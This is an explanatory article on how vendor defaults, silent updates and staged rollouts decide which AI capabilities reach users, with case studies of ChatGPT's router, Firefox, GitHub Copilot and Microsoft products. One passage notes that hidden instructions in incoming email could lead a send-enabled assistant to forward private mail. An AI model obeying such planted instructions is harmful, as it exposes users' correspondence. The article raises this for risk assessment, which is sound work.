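# How Default Settings and Silent Updates Decide Which AI Capabilities Reach Users

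## How an AI capability gets from the vendor to the user

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as summarise a document, search a mailbox or send a message. After a company builds a capability, it still has to be made available, switched on and used, often by different people in different organisations. Vendors, the companies that supply AI models or products with models inside them, control much of the switching on, partly through defaults (the settings that apply when nobody chooses) and partly through updates to products people already have. The digital rights group EFF remarks in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that every software or website update now seems to bring new AI features.

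Few AI products come from a single company. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) describes supply chains in which each organisation provides a component to the others as a service and keeps control of it. As a result, according to Neumann and Singh (2026) in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, each organisation can generally see only the component it manages, and typically nobody sees the whole.

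### An email assistant gains the power to send

Take an invented case. A company sells an assistant that reads a mailbox, answers questions about it and writes drafts, which the user then sends by hand. One day the assistant can send them itself. This is a capability expansion: a change that lets a system already in use do more, reach more data or act with less approval. (The case is invented but not far-fetched. Dust's *Gmail Integration*, a change-log entry from a company that sells AI assistants, announces exactly this step, and by the account of the email-software company Drag, Anthropic's assistant Claude took it in August 2026.)

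Six parties stand between the new capability and the first message that goes out.

| Party | What it can switch | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Releases or retires the model; decides which version a model name stands for | Programmers who build on the model |
| Cloud host | Offers the model on its servers; sets the default version | The product vendor's engineers |
| Product vendor | Builds the sending tool; decides who may have it and whether it starts on or off | Administrators, sometimes users |
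| Operator (the organisation that runs the assistant for its staff) | Buys or cancels the plan; sets the rules for staff | Its staff, if it has noticed |
| Administrator (the person there who controls the settings for everyone) | Allows, limits or blocks sending, if the vendor provides a control | Users and risk staff, if anyone |
| User | Connects the mailbox; approves messages or turns the tool off | Nobody, as a rule, including the people who get the emails |

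The model at the top of this chain writes a request to use a tool, and the product's software carries it out. The developer supplies a model that writes these requests well enough for a product vendor to trust it to send messages. The developer's influence over everyone downstream comes largely from the model's name. A snapshot is a dated model version that the developer says it will keep fixed, while an alias is a name that the developer can point at a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on August 6, 2026 the company updated the model behind the alias "chat-latest", which points to the model that paying ChatGPT users currently get. OpenAI recommends a different model for products in regular use. Choosing a fixed version to avoid the developer's changes is called pinning.

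A model's ID doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and configuration fixed. The systems around the model, including the safety filters and the software that routes requests, can still change, and this occasionally shifts the model's behaviour slightly.

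The cloud host also controls which models its customers can use. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service used to activate each model by hand. On October 15, 2025, AWS made all the models it runs on customers' behalf available by default, although Anthropic's still required a one-time form (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). Access policies that blocked a model still applied, but customers who had kept a model out only by not activating it lost that barrier. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* advised them to write policies instead.

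Microsoft's equivalent service leaves more of the decision with customers, who can choose to move to a new default version as soon as there is one, only when their current version expires, or never automatically. A deployment with upgrades turned off stops working on the day its model retires. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version of an OpenAI model becomes the default.

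At the next step, the product vendor makes sending a product feature. The vendor may well ship the code before users see it, behind a feature flag, which is a remote switch that turns a feature on or off in software already installed. It can then turn the feature on for a growing share of users instead of for everyone at once, which is called a staged rollout. If the assistant starts sending nonsense, few people are affected and the vendor can stop the rollout. Staged rollouts also mean that two colleagues may have different features on the same day. Microsoft labels some new features in its office software "Scheduled", "Rolling out" or "Launched" for each customer, but tells administrators that it cannot give them the exact date on which a change will reach their organisation.

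The vendor also decides whether a feature is off until someone turns it on (opt-in) or on until someone turns it off (opt-out). Alternatively, the vendor can require an active choice, where the user must choose and no option is preselected. Most people leave defaults alone, so this decision has a large effect on which features get used.

One default can also depend on others. When Google (2026) let Gmail users refine AI-written drafts by typing follow-up instructions, the feature was on by default wherever two broader AI settings were already on. An administrator who had accepted those settings, perhaps for other reasons, had in effect accepted this feature too, and would have to revisit that choice to turn it off.

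How much the administrator can do about a new sending tool depends on what the vendor has built. Anthropic gives the owners of a business account a fairly fine set of controls over connectors, the links between Claude and outside services such as Gmail. An owner must enable a connector before anyone in the organisation can use it, and can then set each action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", so that Claude may search the mail but not send any. Microsoft took another course when it let users of its Copilot assistant draft, edit and send Outlook email from inside the chat window. The notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), put the feature on by default for all eligible users and introduced no new controls. (The two cases differ in what the AI does. In Microsoft's version a form opens in the chat and the user sends the message.)

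Finally, the user connects the mailbox and may be able to approve or reject each message. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before sending each email unless the user is in Auto mode. In that mode, Claude can send an email without asking if an automated check does not flag it and the organisation does not require approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

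### Available, enabled and used

Announcements tend to conflate whether a capability is available, enabled or used. A capability is available to people whose plan, region and device entitle them to it, enabled for those among them who have it switched on, and used by those who do something with it. When OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model in ChatGPT in July 2026, free users were not eligible, and people in employer-managed workspaces could be eligible but still lack the model because of an administrator's settings.

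The share of people whom a capability reaches is then a simple product:

**reach = share eligible × share enabled among those × share using it among those**

If N people have accounts, E of them are eligible for a feature, S of those have it switched on and U of those use it, then U/N = (E/N) × (S/E) × (U/S), because E and S cancel. This is an identity, so it can't predict how many people will use the feature, but it does show whose decision changed the total.

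This example calculates reach for the email assistant's sending feature, using invented numbers. The vendor has 1,000,000 accounts, and 60% are on a plan that includes sending. Suppose sending is opt-in, 10% of eligible users turn it on, and half of those use it. Reach is 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 30,000 people. If the vendor instead makes sending opt-out and 5% of eligible users turn it off, 95% have it enabled. The share of enabled users who use it falls, say to 20%, because many of them never wanted it. Reach is then 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.114, or 114,000 people.

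So reach nearly quadruples, with the same model and the same sending tool. But the number of accounts from which the assistant *could* send rises much more, from 60,000 to 570,000. The 114,000 figure is useful for judging the feature's popularity, but the 570,000 is more relevant to the risk of messages going out by mistake, particularly as an enabled feature can come into use without a specific request. Anthropic notes that once a person has connected an app, Claude can bring it into a conversation without the person naming it.

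Vendors define these stages differently, so their figures need careful reading. Microsoft gives administrators a count of the people who have a licence that qualifies them for Copilot or could get one, which comes close to "eligible". In Microsoft's usage report, "Enabled Users" are people with a Copilot licence, whether or not a particular feature is on for them. "Active Users" are those who tried at least one Copilot feature during a period that can be as long as 180 days, so someone who used it once, months ago, may still count.

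### Four levels of disclosure

The assistant can gain the ability to send without anyone at the operator finding out. A vendor can handle notifying the operator in four ways.

A vendor can make a change without telling anyone. Such changes are rarely documented, but Anthropic describes a similar case in its advice to customers. If a model that has not changed behaves oddly, the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure. The customer then notices the effect before learning of the update.

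The vendor can also record a change in a public change log. On May 29, 2026, OpenAI changed how long it keeps cached prompts (stored pieces of what customers send, which make repeat requests faster). For organisations without a zero-retention arrangement, the default went from holding them in memory to keeping them for 24 hours. Some customers would surely want to know that, but the entry is one of thirteen for the month and helps only those who check the log.

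A silent update is a change that takes effect without direct notice to the people running the system, so a change that appears only in a public log still counts as silent.

The third level is a notice sent to the administrator or the user, which is an improvement but can come late. Microsoft (2026) began rolling out Outlook email drafting in Copilot on phones in mid-August, with the feature on by default, and published its notice on August 26. On February 11 and 12, Zendesk (2026), which sells customer-service software, removed a setup step for AI agents that answer email. It announced the change on February 13.

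At the fourth level, notice of a change comes with both the time and the ability to refuse it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in July 2026 the company notified developers using certain older audio models that it would remove those models in January 2027. Six months is generous, but the developers could only prepare for the removal, not decline it. Microsoft's email feature for Copilot Chat similarly falls short, because administrators get a warning but no new switch to go with it, so the warning is of limited use.

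In April 2026, Microsoft introduced a "Deferred release" option, starting with Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). It holds back eligible major features for 30 days so that an organisation can review the features' security and compliance. Organisations have to opt in, because the default is "Standard release", which delivers features as soon as they are generally available.

### Documented and still unseen

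Even if the vendor of the email assistant sends a notice, it may not reach anyone who would object. Microsoft posts its notices in an online Message center. According to Microsoft, compliance administrators are among those whose role does not let them open it, though another administrator can grant them access. People who can open it may miss a relevant notice because there are so many. cloudscout.one's *2026 CW 06 Microsoft 365 Message Center changes* (2026) lists 30 new notices and 30 altered ones in one week of February, and it covers only the common ones. Notices also expire, generally 30 days after the period they describe, so someone who investigates in autumn what changed in spring may find nothing there.

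Administrators also get less advance notice than they used to. Microsoft's *What's new in Message center* lists "launch-day announcements instead of early notifications" among the improvements of April 2026. The company still promises 30 days' notice of major updates that require an administrator to act. But a feature that arrives switched on typically works without any action, so the promise does not seem to cover it, even if an administrator would want to refuse it.

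Documentation can also be inconsistent. One of Anthropic's guides to the Gmail connector says it can read and search email but not send it, while the company's help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, describes sending, replying and forwarding. The help page has also changed. An earlier version said that Claude asked by default before sending each email, with no exception for Auto mode. Even a careful reader of either page could therefore have been wrong about the product.

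This matters for safety because an operator's risk assessment covers only the system the assessor examined. If that system was an assistant that could only draft emails, the assessor may reasonably have given little thought to hidden instructions in an incoming email, since the worst outcome was a strange draft that a person would delete. If the same assistant is later able to send emails without asking, those instructions might get it to forward private correspondence to a stranger. The assessment on file still describes the draft-only assistant, which the operator no longer runs.

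Companies already have procedures for reviewing suppliers, but Kostakis Bouzoukas writes in *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that these traditionally assume the buyer decides when a new version goes live and can reproduce a failure on its own machines. When a model runs on the supplier's servers, both assumptions may be false, and a product's behaviour can change even though the company selling it has shipped no new code.

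## Why people keep default settings, and what this does to AI use

In the invented email assistant example, 10% of people turned sending on when it was off by default, and 5% turned it off when it was on by default. Sending therefore ended up on for 10% of people in the first case and 95% in the second. If everyone picked the setting they liked best, the same group would give the same result in both cases, so the default must be changing what people end up with. Researchers call this a default effect, and it has at least four causes.

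### Why people stay where they start

The most obvious reason people keep default settings is that changing one takes a little time, and finding it may take more. If the benefit is small, keeping the default can be sensible.

Other users keep the default out of inattention. They might gladly switch but never think about it, so a vendor that moves the setting to a more convenient menu doesn't help them if they never open that menu.

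A default can also look like a recommendation, because users may assume that the vendor knows its product and has picked the setting that suits most people. Sometimes the vendor says so. When ChatGPT users gained a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes in August 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said that "Most users will want Auto".

Finally, people who have only used the default may have a wrong idea of the alternative. This is easy to miss because they may be paying attention and will sincerely say that they prefer what they have.

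### How large the effect is

Researchers pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total, and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. For a yes-or-no choice, by a standard conversion, an effect of this size multiplies the odds by e^(πd/√3), or about 3.4. So if half of people would pick an option when there is no default, about 77% would end up with it when it is the default.

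That is a large average effect, but results varied widely between studies. Most found that people were more likely to choose an option when it was the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Effects were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people took the default as advice or as the way things already were. These differences explained only part of the variation, so the 0.68 average doesn't reliably predict the effect of a particular setting in a particular product.

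Researchers also dispute how far to trust averages like this one. Journals publish striking results more readily than null results, so a pool of published studies can exaggerate an effect or show one where none exists. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, including defaults) and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year with a correction for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04. By the conversion above, an effect of 0.43 would move people from 50% to 69%, while an effect of 0.04 would move them from 50% to 52%.

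This should lower confidence in defaults somewhat, and the 0.68 may well be too high. But the corrected figure is an average over many kinds of nudge, including reminders and labels, and some of them could work well even if the average is near zero. Defaults also differ from most nudges in that they don't have to persuade anybody. Unlike a label, which has no effect on people who never look at it, a default applies even to people who never look at the setting.

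### The search-engine experiment

Better evidence comes from a field experiment whose designers registered their analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why Google has such a large share of web search, and in particular how much of that share comes from being the default.

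The researchers recruited US adults from an online survey panel in March and April 2024. All used Chrome, where Google is the default search engine, or Microsoft Edge, where Bing is the default. 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension for two months and met the study's other conditions. Before the experiment, 96% of participants did most of their searching on Google.

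The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups.

| Group | What participants did | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read how to change their browser bookmarks | Bing's share did not change |
| Active choice | Named the search engine they wanted as their default, then followed instructions for setting it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Default change | Could take $10 to use Bing for two days; got no reminder afterwards | 81% accepted; 46% of those who switched still used Bing after two months |
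| Switch bonus | Could take $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then made an active choice | 58% switched for $10; 33% of those kept Bing |

The active-choice result is surprising if people keep defaults mainly because switching is inconvenient. The researchers asked people directly which search engine they wanted and showed them how to get it, but only 1.2% of Google users switched. That is about two people, since the final analysis included only 149 Google users in this group. Among the few participants who started on Bing, 14% used the same opportunity to move to Google.

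However, the people who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks then had the same choice, and a third of them kept Bing. The difference was that they had now tried it. Their ratings of its quality rose by 0.6 standard deviations. In an exit survey of those who actively chose to keep it, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Google's default position therefore seems to work partly by keeping people from finding out what the alternative is like.

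Participants in the default-change group were paid to use Bing for only two days. After that, they were free to return to Google, but nobody asked them to choose again. Bing's share among those who had switched fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those still on Bing who were asked why, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, while 42% had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

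Comparing the two paid groups gives a rough idea of how much of this was inertia. At two weeks, 60% of the switchers in the default-change group were on Bing, compared with 33% of the $10 switch-bonus group after they had made an active choice. The groups aren't quite alike, since more people will accept the default-change group's two-day commitment than the switch-bonus group's two-week one. But people who agreed to two weeks presumably minded Bing less, and they had longer to get used to it, so they should have been more likely to stay.

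Many people also cared little which search engine they used, and defaults have the most influence over people who are close to indifferent. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%. Offering $10 raised it to 64%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, so a sizeable minority felt strongly.

Allcott and colleagues then used these results to simulate policies. Making Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points but cost consumers $73 per person per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing anyway. Setting Bing as the default and asking people to choose after some time would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

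A prompt that asks people to choose a setting for an AI feature before they have used it largely collects their guesses about the feature. This is a problem for the view that active choice is neutral. Letting people try the feature first gives better-informed answers, but some AI features can do damage during the trial. An assistant that can send email, unlike Bing, may cause harm during a two-week trial.

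There are reasons to be careful with the numbers. The participants were younger, richer and more educated than US adults in general, and they all take surveys for money. Microsoft supplied data from Bing, three of the five authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and participants changed the setting by hand, whereas a vendor changes a default without the user doing anything. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment meant to fix the last two problems. It has fifteen conditions, nine of them on iPhones, and in some of these a script changes the search engine automatically. The paper describes the design but reports no findings.

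### When a user switches

The model behind the experiment gives a simple rule for when somebody will leave a default. Suppose a user believes the alternative is better than the default by an amount b in every two-week period. (If they think it is worse, b is negative.) Switching has a one-off cost σ, covering the time and bother. The user also values a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now. The total value of switching is then b + δb + δ²b + …, which adds up to b/(1 − δ), so a user who is paying attention switches if:

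**b > σ(1 − δ)**

Suppose, for illustration, that the switching cost is equivalent to $5 and δ is 0.99. The right-hand side is then 5 cents. Anyone who expects to gain more than 5 cents a fortnight should switch, because the effort comes once and the benefit lasts for years. So for a setting that people use all the time, a modest switching cost can't explain much inertia among attentive, patient users. Those who would gain more than 5 cents a fortnight but don't switch are either inattentive or wrong about b.

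The model deals with attention by assuming that a share φ of users never consider the choice at all. They keep the default however good the alternative is. Everyone else gets round to it eventually, so in the long run:

**share using the alternative = (1 − φ) × share of attentive users for whom b > σ(1 − δ)**

Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching costs were negligible and that φ was 34%.

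Suppose φ is 34%, switching is free, and half of the attentive users want an AI feature. If the feature is opt-in, only the attentive users who want it have it on, which is 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33, or 33% of users. If it is opt-out, everyone who never looks also has it on, which brings the total to 0.33 + 0.34 = 0.67, or 67%. Making the feature opt-out instead of opt-in roughly doubles the number of people who have it on, without changing anyone's opinion of it.

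The gap between the two results is exactly φ, however many attentive users want the feature. If only a tenth of them did, the enabled share would be 6.6% under opt-in and 40.6% under opt-out. So a high enabled share is weak evidence that people like an opt-out feature.

The 34% figure comes from desktop search engines and is only illustrative for AI. People use a search engine many times a day and can see which one they are using. An AI feature may be more obvious, if it puts a large button in the middle of the screen, or much less obvious, if it reads documents in the background, so the share of people who never attend to it could be well above or below 34%.

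Attentive users also take time to act, because in the model they consider the choice only in some periods. Suppose they have a 50% chance of considering it in any two-week period (again an invented figure). The opt-out feature would still be on for about 84% of users two weeks after launch, and for about 69% after eight weeks. If a vendor reports how many people have a new feature switched on two weeks after launch, that count includes people who will turn it off but haven't yet considered the choice.

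If inattentive users have the same tastes as everyone else, half of them end up with the wrong setting under either default. That is 17% of all users, who lack a feature they would like under opt-in or have one running that they don't want under opt-out. Since both defaults produce the same number of mistakes, the choice has to depend on how bad each mistake is. An unwanted writing suggestion is a small annoyance, but an unwanted agent with access to someone's accounts is a bigger problem, particularly because these users are assumed not to be paying attention.

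OpenAI's defaults in autumn 2026 fit this reasoning quite well. Its Codex coding app suggests the user's next message by default, and accepting a suggestion doesn't send it. OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and can use connected apps, are off by default for large organisations.

### ChatGPT's router

In August 2025, a new default in ChatGPT changed how many people used reasoning models, one of the more important AI capabilities. These models work through a problem before they answer, which makes them slower and more expensive but better at hard questions. Before that month, users who wanted one generally had to pick it from a menu of models with names like "o3" and "o4-mini".

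On August 7 OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 and made it the default for all logged-in users. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models behind a router. According to Fortune (2025), the router switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. Users therefore no longer had to know that reasoning models existed.

Three days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison concluded that few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o, the previous default.

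The old figure for free users probably doesn't reflect a considered judgment on reasoning models, since some of these users had surely never heard of such models and others may not have understood the menu. The new figure counts people whose questions the router sent to a reasoning model, whether or not they wanted to wait for the answer, so it doesn't measure demand either. When the vendor's software decides when to use a capability, there is little difference between having it enabled and using it.

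Nor was this an experiment. There was no control group, and OpenAI changed several other things at the same time:

- It retired several older models on the day GPT-5 launched, as Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, recorded with some surprise. People who had deliberately stayed with GPT-4o had to use something else.
- Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, so the 24% mixes the router's decisions with their own.
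- The figures date from the first days of a gradual release, when curiosity about the new model was at its height and some users did not have it yet.
- Usage limits were moving too. On August 12 OpenAI gave Plus users 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week. That came after Altman's figures and can't explain them, but it would muddy any comparison with later months.

Even so, the router is probably the main reason for the rise among free users. Fewer than 1% of them had been choosing a reasoning model on a given day, and curiosity alone probably wouldn't have multiplied that share by seven within days. The Plus figure is harder to interpret.

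Defaults also affected people who had already chosen to use reasoning. In September 2025 OpenAI added a control for how long GPT-5 Thinking works on a question. It made the shorter "Standard" setting the default, saying that some users found the answers slow. Plus users had previously had the longer setting, now called "Extended". To get it back, they had to select it themselves, and the app would then remember their choice.

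On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap plan. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. OpenAI wrote that it made the change "to maximize choice".

Press reports gave other reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises a WIRED report in which a source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Sending more questions to expensive models also costs OpenAI money. The company told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free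 Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a bet that many people wouldn't look at which model they were using.

These explanations are compatible. If the report about daily users is right, some people disliked the slower answers enough to use ChatGPT less instead of changing the setting, a response the switching rule leaves out. That is evidence against the router as OpenAI had built it. The claim about choice is weaker, because free users could already choose reasoning by hand before August 2025, and under 1% did so on a given day. If they went back to their old habits after December, the change took reasoning away from most of those who had been getting it, though they could still select it from a menu.

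(The router had another job, sending conversations that showed signs of distress to models better suited to them, and free users lost that too.)

OpenAI has changed the free default again since then. In August 2026 it announced that free users would move to GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). On October 7 it announced GPT-6 for all plans, with free and Go users getting GPT-6 Luna from the next day (Moon, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, 2026). At the end of October, though, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default. The exact model is therefore uncertain, but both accounts put free users on a Luna model while paying users get the larger Sol.

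The Think button doesn't restore what free users had in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that the button makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model, so free users can no longer reach OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI objected to the article calling the free service restricted and said Luna was an improvement on the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant, and both points are true. In the reach formula, the December 2025 change lowered the share of eligible people who had automatic reasoning enabled. Keeping Sol for paying customers lowers the share of people who are eligible, and even an attentive user can get around that only by paying.

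### Firefox's off switch

Few people turn AI features on by hand, and rough figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, suggest that few turn them off either. After its chief executive talked in interviews about bringing AI into the browser, the reaction was so hostile that Mozilla hurried out controls that let people turn off some or all of Firefox's AI features. *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026) reports that in the following months, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features.

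Enzor-DeMeo, the chief executive, warns against taking this to mean that nearly everyone is happy. He cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

The arithmetic supports his caution. The share of people who turn AI off is the share who consider the control multiplied by the share of those who want AI off. If 66% of Firefox users considered it, Mozilla's 1% figure means that about 1.5% of those who considered it wanted AI off. If only 2% considered it, the same figure means that half of them wanted AI off. The figure is consistent with both cases and everything in between.

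People may also leave a feature on because it doesn't bother them. Mozilla counts translation in Firefox as AI, and Enzor-DeMeo reports that most people found it useful, while features closer to generative AI were more likely to be turned off. A person may object to AI in general but not mind a small button they never press. To learn what users want, Mozilla would have to ask a random sample of them, ideally after they had tried the features. The search experiment suggests that even then, their answers would depend on what they had already used.

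The control still has some value. Enzor-DeMeo concludes that people value having a way out, whether or not they take it. He has an interest in that conclusion because Firefox now advertises choice as its selling point, but it is reasonable. A control that 1% of people use can also matter a great deal to those people.

### Designs that make refusal harder

Vendors choose the default, and they can also affect how hard it is to change. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) spent four months from autumn 2024 collecting 90 design examples from 53 apps and websites, all of which existed before they added generative AI. They drew on their own software, suggestions from friends and colleagues, and an open call on the social network Mastodon. The sample isn't representative and they give no percentages, so it can show that a design exists but not how common it is.

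Some of the designs make refusing harder. In the note-taking app Notion, a new database came with an AI summary field. Users could delete any other field but could only "ignore" this one. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the list of conversations, and users couldn't remove it. Strava, an app for recording exercise, introduced AI comments on people's activities with no option to turn them off. In the switching rule, this makes σ infinite for anyone who wants to stay with the app.

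Other designs make refusal temporary. Beignon and colleagues found that apps often offer "maybe later" where one would expect "no". Users then have to keep refusing, although accepting takes one click and lasts. A person who has a 5% chance of accepting each time, and sees the offer once a month, has a 46% chance of accepting within a year.

Some designs also lead people to use a feature by accident. Pressing the space bar on an empty line in Notion opened its AI assistant, while every other command required a slash. WhatsApp let people ask Meta's AI questions in the same search bar they use to find contacts and old messages. Accidental uses can end up in usage statistics such as Microsoft's count of active Copilot users.

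Not all of this is objectionable, because vendors have to put new features where people can see them, and the search experiment showed that people can underrate something they have never tried. A large button may help users discover that they like a feature. Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that these designs are not deceptive in the usual sense, because people know they are using AI, and they don't claim that anyone intended harm. Their main objection is environmental. They consider a default bad partly because more AI use consumes more energy, and a user who likes the feature may not share that view.

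A narrower objection, which doesn't depend on the environmental argument, is that vendors often make a feature easier to find than its off switch. In the same collection, AI features had bright colours and several entry points, whereas opting out of having one's data used for AI training on the social network X took five steps. This design draws attention to accepting but not to refusing, so a larger share of attentive users doesn't lead to more considered choices.

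Beignon and colleagues also note that users of cloud software have little power to refuse changes, because the vendor can alter the interface for everyone overnight. Users can complain, and this sometimes works. Meta paused an AI image tool on Instagram after a backlash, which in effect reversed its default. Mozilla also added its AI controls in response to a backlash.

OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o only partly and temporarily. When the company retired the model in August 2025, its loss was the biggest complaint that Willison found among ChatGPT users on Reddit. Within a week OpenAI had put GPT-4o back in the menu, but only for paying users, and GPT-5 remained the default. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so two weeks later.

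People also have to notice a change before they can complain about it. Anyone used to GPT-4o could see that it was gone. When free users' questions stopped going to a reasoning model that December, their answers arrived faster, but they had never chosen that model and may not have known about it.

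## How workplace software turns on AI for whole organisations

If a workplace administrator never considers a new AI feature, the vendor's default applies to the entire staff, including people who would have had a firm opinion about it.

A rollout usually starts with a notice, in the administrators' portal or a public change log, that a default will change on a certain date. Until then, nothing changes for users, and administrators can choose their own setting. On that date, the new default applies to any setting nobody has configured, while choices administrators have already made generally remain in place. Users then find the feature in their software, often without having heard about it. The vendor treats an administrator's silence as consent, but can't tell whether the administrator approved the change or never saw the notice.

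Suppose that 34% of administrators never consider the setting, as in the search-engine experiment, and that half of the others want the feature. (Nobody knows the true share. Checking settings is part of an administrator's job, but there are a great many to check.) Across many organisations of the same size, an opt-out feature would be on for 67% of employees, the same as if they had each decided for themselves. Within any one organisation, though, it is on for everyone or for no one. In a company of 10,000 whose administrator missed the notice, everyone gets the feature, although 3,300 of them would have turned it off. If the feature were opt-in, the same administrator would keep it from the 3,300 who would have turned it on.

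### GitHub's default for new models

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, sells GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can run on models from several AI developers. Administrators on Copilot's business plans used to turn on each new model by hand. GitHub's July 29 announcement, *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), changed that.

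Under the new policy, a model is on by default once it leaves preview and becomes generally available. Administrators had 28 days to change the policy before it affected users. From August 26, models labelled "unconfigured" would become "inherits default" and follow the policy, which was on unless someone turned it off. GitHub promised not to change the setting for any model that an administrator had explicitly enabled or disabled. Regardless of the policy, open-weight models, which anyone can download, stayed off, as did models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

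The change didn't reach everyone on the announced day. According to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026), enforcement began on August 26 and reached customers at different times through September 1. By then the label had changed to "Delegate to default policy".

Three administrators with different habits would have ended up as follows.

| What the administrator did | Existing models | A model released later |
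|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eligible models come on | On at release |
| Disabled one model | That model stays off; other unconfigured ones come on | On at release, even if it succeeds the disabled one |
| Switched the policy off | Unconfigured models stay off; explicitly enabled ones stay on | Off until someone enables it |

Suppose the second administrator disabled a model because it had mishandled passwords in the company's code. GitHub recorded only that she had disabled that named model. When the developer releases a successor with the same fault, GitHub treats it as a new model and turns it on, which may surprise her.

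The first administrator had 28 days to consider the policy, but gets no such period for later models. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* recommends keeping up with new releases, which the company announces in its change log. If GitHub announces a new model only there, the model arrives as a silent update.

The third administrator has gone back to approving models one at a time. A large customer can instead switch the policy off for just the parts of its business that have stricter requirements. In May 2026, GitHub also began letting customers allow specific models in specific parts of the business (GitHub, 2026).

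GitHub handled this change considerately by the usual standards. It set a date, provided a single off switch and promised to respect earlier decisions. Its exclusions mean that customers must make a deliberate decision before they get a model with different data terms. But they can get a much more capable model without making one, as long as the model is generally available and the data terms are the same.

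In August, GitHub was considering removing the inherited state and requiring an explicit decision on the policy.

### Four changes at Microsoft

Microsoft made similar changes to several workplace products in 2025 and 2026, but the details varied between products. Power BI makes charts and reports from business data, Fabric is the larger data platform around it, Viva Glint runs staff surveys, and SharePoint stores documents and internal websites.

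| Product | Notice and start | Who was affected | How to opt out | What the feature can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power BI | Start given as September 5 or 7, 2025 | Organisations with Copilot already on | Turn the setting on, then off, before the start | Any report, data model or data agent the user can access |
| Fabric | January 13 for February 12, 2026 | All organisations | Turn the setting on, then off, before the start | Nothing new until someone sets up computing capacity for Copilot |
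| Viva Glint | January 27 for early March 2026 | All customers | Restrict Copilot in a different control panel | Survey data the user can already see |
| SharePoint | Mid-June 2026, with no end date | Users with a paid Copilot licence | Limit it to chosen sites, or to none | Sites and documents the user can open, including editing where the user may edit |

Power BI's standalone Copilot, a full-screen chat that finds data and answers questions about it, launched switched off. When Microsoft decided to turn it on by default, administrators who wanted to keep it off had to turn it on and immediately off again. Pinheiro, in *Standalone Copilot in Power BI will be turned on by default*, explains that this is how an organisation tells Microsoft it would rather wait. Without this step, a setting deliberately left off looks the same as one nobody has touched, so an administrator who saw that it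 was off and left it alone would have got the feature anyway. Microsoft used the same procedure for Fabric five months later, according to its *Tenant setting update* (2026). GitHub avoided the problem by giving "disabled" and "unconfigured" separate labels.

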